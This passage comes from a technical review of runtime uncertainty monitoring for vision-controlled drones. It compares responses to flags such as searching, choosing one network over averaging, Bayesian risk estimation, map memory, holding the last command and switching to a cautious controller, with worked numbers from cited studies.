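For example, let x be the width of a square gate as a share of the image's width, and suppose the training images have density p(x) = 2x between 0 and 1, so narrow gates are rare. In a square image, the gate's share of the area is z = x², so dz/dx = 2x and p(z) = 2x/2x = 1, and all gates look equally ordinary when measured by area. With z = x⁴, the density becomes 1/(2x²), and the narrowest gates look the most ordinary. A density alarm would therefore treat the same images differently depending on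 which measure it used.

Choosing the features therefore involves judging which differences matter. Feng and colleagues point out that a new background, such as countryside instead of a town, can trigger many alarms unrelated to danger, so their monitor looks for unusual motion between video frames instead. The version for small computers takes 58.3 milliseconds per check on a Raspberry Pi. Monitoring motion suits a car surrounded by traffic, but a drone hovering in front of an empty wall would detect no unusual motion.

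Examples of hazards also help when the aim is to detect unknown ones. Loukovitis and colleagues trained their sorting network with examples of unknown objects, and its performance dropped significantly when those examples came from an unrelated source. The dirty-lens detector of Arnez and colleagues likewise needed both clean and dirty images.

An uncertainty score can run without a list of hazards and may catch one that no specific check covers, so it can usefully supplement a target count. But to find out how many two-gate views the score misses, a designer still has to collect such views and test the score on them.

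## What the system can do after a flag

A flag helps only if the system then does something that makes the scene less dangerous. The right action depends on the hazard:

| Scene | Useful response | Response that fails |
|---|---|---|
| No target in view | Turn or climb to search for it | Hovering with a fixed heading, because the view stays empty |
| Several possible targets | Choose one and stay with it | Averaging the commands |
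| Unknown cause | Slow down, hold position or hand over control | Continuing at full speed |

An aircraft on approach cannot stop to search, so handing over guidance matters more. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* uses the predicted uncertainty to help determine whether the vision system counts as available. If it is unavailable, the crew or another instrument has to guide the landing, or the aircraft has to climb away.

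A single uncertainty score is not enough to choose between these responses. In the earlier two-gate calculation, narrow peaks at +1 and −1 metre per second had the same variance as one broad Gaussian around zero. If the peaks come from a scene with two gates and the broad Gaussian from an empty scene, a variance threshold will flag both scenes or neither.

The shape of the distribution of predicted velocities can distinguish the empty scene from the two-gate scene. In the empty scene, 38% of the predictions lie within 0.5 metres per second of the average, while in the two-gate scene almost none do. Arnez and colleagues suggest treating multiple peaks as a sign that the system has to make a decision. This sign is imperfect, because an empty view can also produce two peaks if some networks predict a left turn and others a right turn.

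### Following one network instead of the average

To keep the drone from steering between two gates, Arnez and colleagues replaced averaging with a different rule in the workshop version of their study. They tried it on the full version of their system:

1. Run each of the five control networks on all 32 encodings of the image.
2. Calculate how strongly each network's command depends on the encoding.
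3. Select the network with the weakest dependence.
4. Use the peaks of its predicted distribution instead of the overall average.

The measure of dependence is the mutual information between the command y and the encoding z:

I(y; z, w) = ∫ KL(π(y | z, w) ‖ π(y)) p(z) dz

Here π(y | z, w) is the distribution of commands that a network with weights w predicts from one encoding, π(y) is the average of those distributions over all encodings, and p(z) is the distribution of encodings. If one network predicts +1 for half of the encodings and −1 for the other half, with little noise, its mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69. Another network predicts +1 for every encoding and has mutual information of 0, so the drone follows that network to one of the gates.

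A low value means a network's command is steady, which does not make it correct. A network that issued the same command for every image would score 0. When the view is empty, the rule might therefore select the network most biased toward turning right.

Arnez and colleagues estimate the mutual information with a formula that appears to compare each network's prediction with the combined predictions of all five networks. The rule would then work much like a majority vote. If three networks always predict +1 and two always predict −1, each network in the majority scores −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, and each in the minority scores −ln 0.4, or about 0.92.

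The table shows the average number of gates passed, out of 32.

| Command the drone follows | Milder gate shifts | Stronger gate shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all predictions | 19.77 | 9.22 |
| Peaks of the selected network | 28.88 | 23.05 |

The drone passed 46% more gates with the milder shifts and 2.5 times as many with the stronger ones. The gain with the stronger shifts was almost 14 gates, far larger than the gap of about 5 between the best and worst of the five versions that flew with averaged commands.

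But the new rule also made the drone fly more slowly. It used the lowest predicted forward speed and, for the other three velocities, the lowest of the peaks. A slower drone gets more images per metre and has more time to turn towards the next gate, so we can't credit the gain to uncertainty alone. Two further tests would help separate the causes. One would average the commands but fly at the same reduced speed. The other would use the commands of a network picked at random, which would also avoid steering between the gates.

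The published rule selects a network again for every image. If two networks have similar scores but would steer the drone towards different gates, the selection can alternate between them, and the drone again flies roughly straight ahead. To commit to one gate, the software would have to keep its choice until the drone has passed through, or until another gate scores better by a set margin.

### Estimating risk before choosing an action

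Because simple rules about uncertainty gave overlapping results, Arnez and colleagues proposed a chain of three components for deciding what to do:

- Monitors check sensors, network outputs and the surroundings, and each gives a yes-or-no verdict.
- A Bayesian network, which is a graph of variables linked by conditional probabilities, combines these verdicts with the predicted distributions. It estimates the probability of each critical event, and the software uses this together with the event's severity to compute the risk.
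- A behaviour tree selects an action.

Experts supply the links in the Bayesian network, for example from a fault tree, which is a diagram of how individual failures combine into an accident. The probabilities come from the system's data.

A simplified example shows how this could identify the hazard. Suppose 90% of views contain one gate, 6% contain none and 4% contain two. An uncertainty flag goes off on 5% of the one-gate views and 80% of the others. A separate check finds two peaks in 2% of one-gate views, 10% of empty views and 70% of two-gate views. If the two checks are independent for each kind of view, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

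| Evidence | One gate | No gate | Two gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag alone | 36% | 38% | 26% |
| Flag and two peaks | 3% | 17% | 80% |
| Flag and one peak | 46% | 45% | 10% |

After a flag alone, all three scenes remain plausible, so slowing down is sensible. If the second check then finds two peaks, the system can reasonably choose a gate. In a real system, both checks would use the same predictions, so their errors would be related and the second check would add less information than it does here.

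Whether to act also depends on how much is lost if the action proves needless. If a needless intervention causes a loss of c and a needed one prevents a loss of b, intervening is worthwhile when the probability of a hazard is above c/(b + c). With b = 20, slowing down (c = 1) is worthwhile above about 5%, while an emergency landing (c = 20) is worthwhile only above 50%. A system can therefore slow down on weak evidence and keep drastic actions for stronger evidence.

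*Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment* (2025) explains that a behaviour tree runs by sending signals called ticks from the root through control nodes to the leaves, which are actions or conditions. Each node that receives a tick returns "success", "failure" or "running". A tree for the gate drone could try its branches in a fixed order: follow the neural networks if the risk is low, search if no gate is in view, choose a gate if there are several, and otherwise hover. Arnez and colleagues describe only the search behaviour, which would bring the drone back to a view with acceptable uncertainty.

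They left the whole chain for future work. CEA's later drone supervisors follow a similar idea, but the public accounts do not measure how much the supervisors help.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a later, more closely related risk estimate for automated valet parking. The method uses hazard analysis and fault trees to find the operating conditions that affect an object detector. A Bayesian network combines these conditions with the uncertainty from the data and the model. During operation, the network uses current observations of the surroundings to estimate the detector's expected performance and the variance of that estimate.

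Such estimates depend on probabilities that can change between places. *ReSonAte* (2021), an earlier framework for estimating risk during operation, argues that hazard information collected at design time is not enough. Suppose the drone in the example above moves to a course where 20% of views contain two gates and 74% contain one. Views that raise the same flag would then contain two gates 65% of the time instead of 26%.

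### Remembering where the gates are

A drone that remembers the course can often handle empty and ambiguous views without a flag. Kaufmann, Gehrig and colleagues (2018), in *Beauty and the Beast*, gave a racing drone a rough map of the gates from one demonstration flight. A neural network estimates the next gate's position relative to the drone and predicts a variance for that estimate. A Kalman filter for each gate then combines the new measurement with the stored position. In one dimension, the update is

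new position = old position + P/(P + σ²) × (measurement − old position)

where P is the variance of the stored position and σ² is the variance of the measurement. Suppose the stored position has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and a new measurement differs from it by 3 metres. If the network predicts a standard deviation of 0.5 metres for the measurement, the stored position moves by 1.5 metres. If it predicts 5 metres, the position moves by only 3 centimetres.

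A view without a gate therefore does little harm as long as the predicted variance is high. To teach their model this, Kaufmann and colleagues first trained the position estimate on images with a visible gate, then froze that part and trained the variance output on a larger set that included images without gates. The perception model of Arnez and colleagues had no such training.

The software also uses the map to tell two gates apart. It assigns each measurement to the closest gate on the map and discards it unless that gate is next on the course. It tracks the order by detecting when the drone passes through a gate.

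In simulation, Kaufmann and colleagues compared this drone with one that always needed the next gate in view. The comparison drone completed a lap only on the simplest of three tracks and passed at most one or two gates on the others. The drone with the map succeeded on all three and handled gates up to 2 metres from their expected positions. On a real 80-metre track, it completed three laps at up to 2 metres per second.

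Its network estimates only one gate per image, however, and *AlphaPilot* (Foehn, Brescianini and colleagues, 2021) reports that it performs poorly when several are visible. The AlphaPilot drone detects the corners of every visible gate, groups them by gate, and matches each group to the best-fitting gate on the map. Extra gates then improve the drone's position estimate. On a test course with two gates, the drone flew several laps even though the gates were out of view most of the time.

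Memory did not remove the hazard completely. Foehn and colleagues report that their drone completed a race course in every attempt at 5 metres per second and in 60% of attempts at 8 metres per second. At higher speeds, it crashed when its motion tracking failed while no gate was visible.

A more recent racing drone, described in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing*, also tries to prevent empty views. Its planner turns the camera towards the next gate early, which raised a measure of gate visibility from 71% to 80%. Matching visible gates to the map reduced the average position error from 1.04 to 0.56 metres. But the gates on its course are identical, so a large enough position error could make the software match the wrong one. The drone also follows a path computed before the race and cannot plan a new one after such an error.

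An alarm for these drones could use the uncertainty of the remembered position instead of that of a single image. The filter's variance grows while no gate is in view. Suppose it starts at 0.04 square metres, a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, and grows by 0.01 with each image. At 30 images per second, the standard deviation reaches 50 centimetres after 0.7 seconds. Raising the flag at that point would catch long gaps between sightings without triggering on short ones. The drone could then use its map to decide where to search, which it could not do on an unknown course.

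### Holding the last command

When the cause of a flag is unknown, the system can simply reject the new command and keep the previous one. *Confidence-Gated Vision-Only Heading Alignment for UAV–UGV Cooperative Systems* (Ahmari, Hemmati and colleagues, 2026) tests this on recordings of a drone and a ground vehicle. A vision system predicts the heading the drone needs to align with the vehicle. The software accepts a new heading only if the vehicle fills at least 2.6% of the image and recent predictions have a standard deviation of at most 0.26 degrees.

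They compared two responses to a rejected heading. One keeps the last command, and the other blends a fraction of the new prediction into it. They also added noise to the vehicle's apparent size or position in the image. The table gives the average error of the commands, in degrees, under the strongest noise of each kind.

| Images | Headings accepted | Always follow the prediction | Freeze when rejected | Blend when rejected |
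|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 0.094 | 0.102 | 0.100 |
| Noisy size | 54% | 0.228 | 0.350 | 0.248 |
| Noisy position | 1.6% | 0.748 | 3.215 | 0.496 |

On clean images, the check correctly picked out poor predictions but still made the commands slightly worse. The figures imply that the rejected predictions were off by about 0.25 degrees on average, nearly three times the error of the accepted ones. But the frozen commands that replaced them were off by about 0.46 degrees. An alarm that detects errors well can therefore still do harm if the fallback is worse than the output it replaces.

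Blending was better than always following the prediction only when position noise was strong, and in that case it reduced the error by a third. Blending would be a poor response to two gates, for the same reason as averaging. The test used recordings, so the commands could not affect the next camera image.

### Switching to a more cautious controller

The drone can also change how strongly it reacts to its camera. *Uncertainty Quantification-Based Switching Control Method for Vision-Based Object Tracking* (Fernández Castaño, 2024) tests this on a simulated drone that follows a car through varying amounts of dust. Five object detectors, each trained on a different part of the data, locate the car, and their disagreement is the uncertainty score. When the score exceeds a threshold, the drone switches from a fast controller to one less sensitive to noise and keeps that controller until the next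 take-off.

The table shows the average tracking error at the end of 25 flights for each threshold. The error combines the car's offset in the image with the error in its apparent size.

| Threshold | Time with the cautious controller | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.301 |
| 5 | 98% | 0.366 |
| 10 | 64% | 0.301 |
| 15 | 26% | 0.220 |
| 20 | 6% | 0.407 |
| Never switch | 0% | 0.394 |

At the best threshold, the error was 27% lower than with the cautious controller alone and 44% lower than with the fast one alone. At a threshold of 10, the drone spent 64% of the time under cautious control and did no better than with the cautious controller alone.

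The evidence for this benefit is weak. Thresholds of 0 and 5 led to almost the same use of the two controllers, yet their errors differed by 0.065. That difference is nearly as large as the 0.081 advantage of the best threshold over constant cautious control, so much of that advantage could be chance. Fernández Castaño also selected the best threshold on the same flights used to measure its benefit.

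The choice of controller affected the uncertainty score. In similar amounts of dust, the average score was 5.3 with the cautious controller and 6.7 with the fast one. A falling score after a switch may therefore mean only that the drone is flying more gently. If the software switched back whenever the score fell, it could alternate between the two controllers. Waiting until the next take-off to switch back prevents this, but a single false alarm then leaves the drone with the cautious controller for the rest of the flight.
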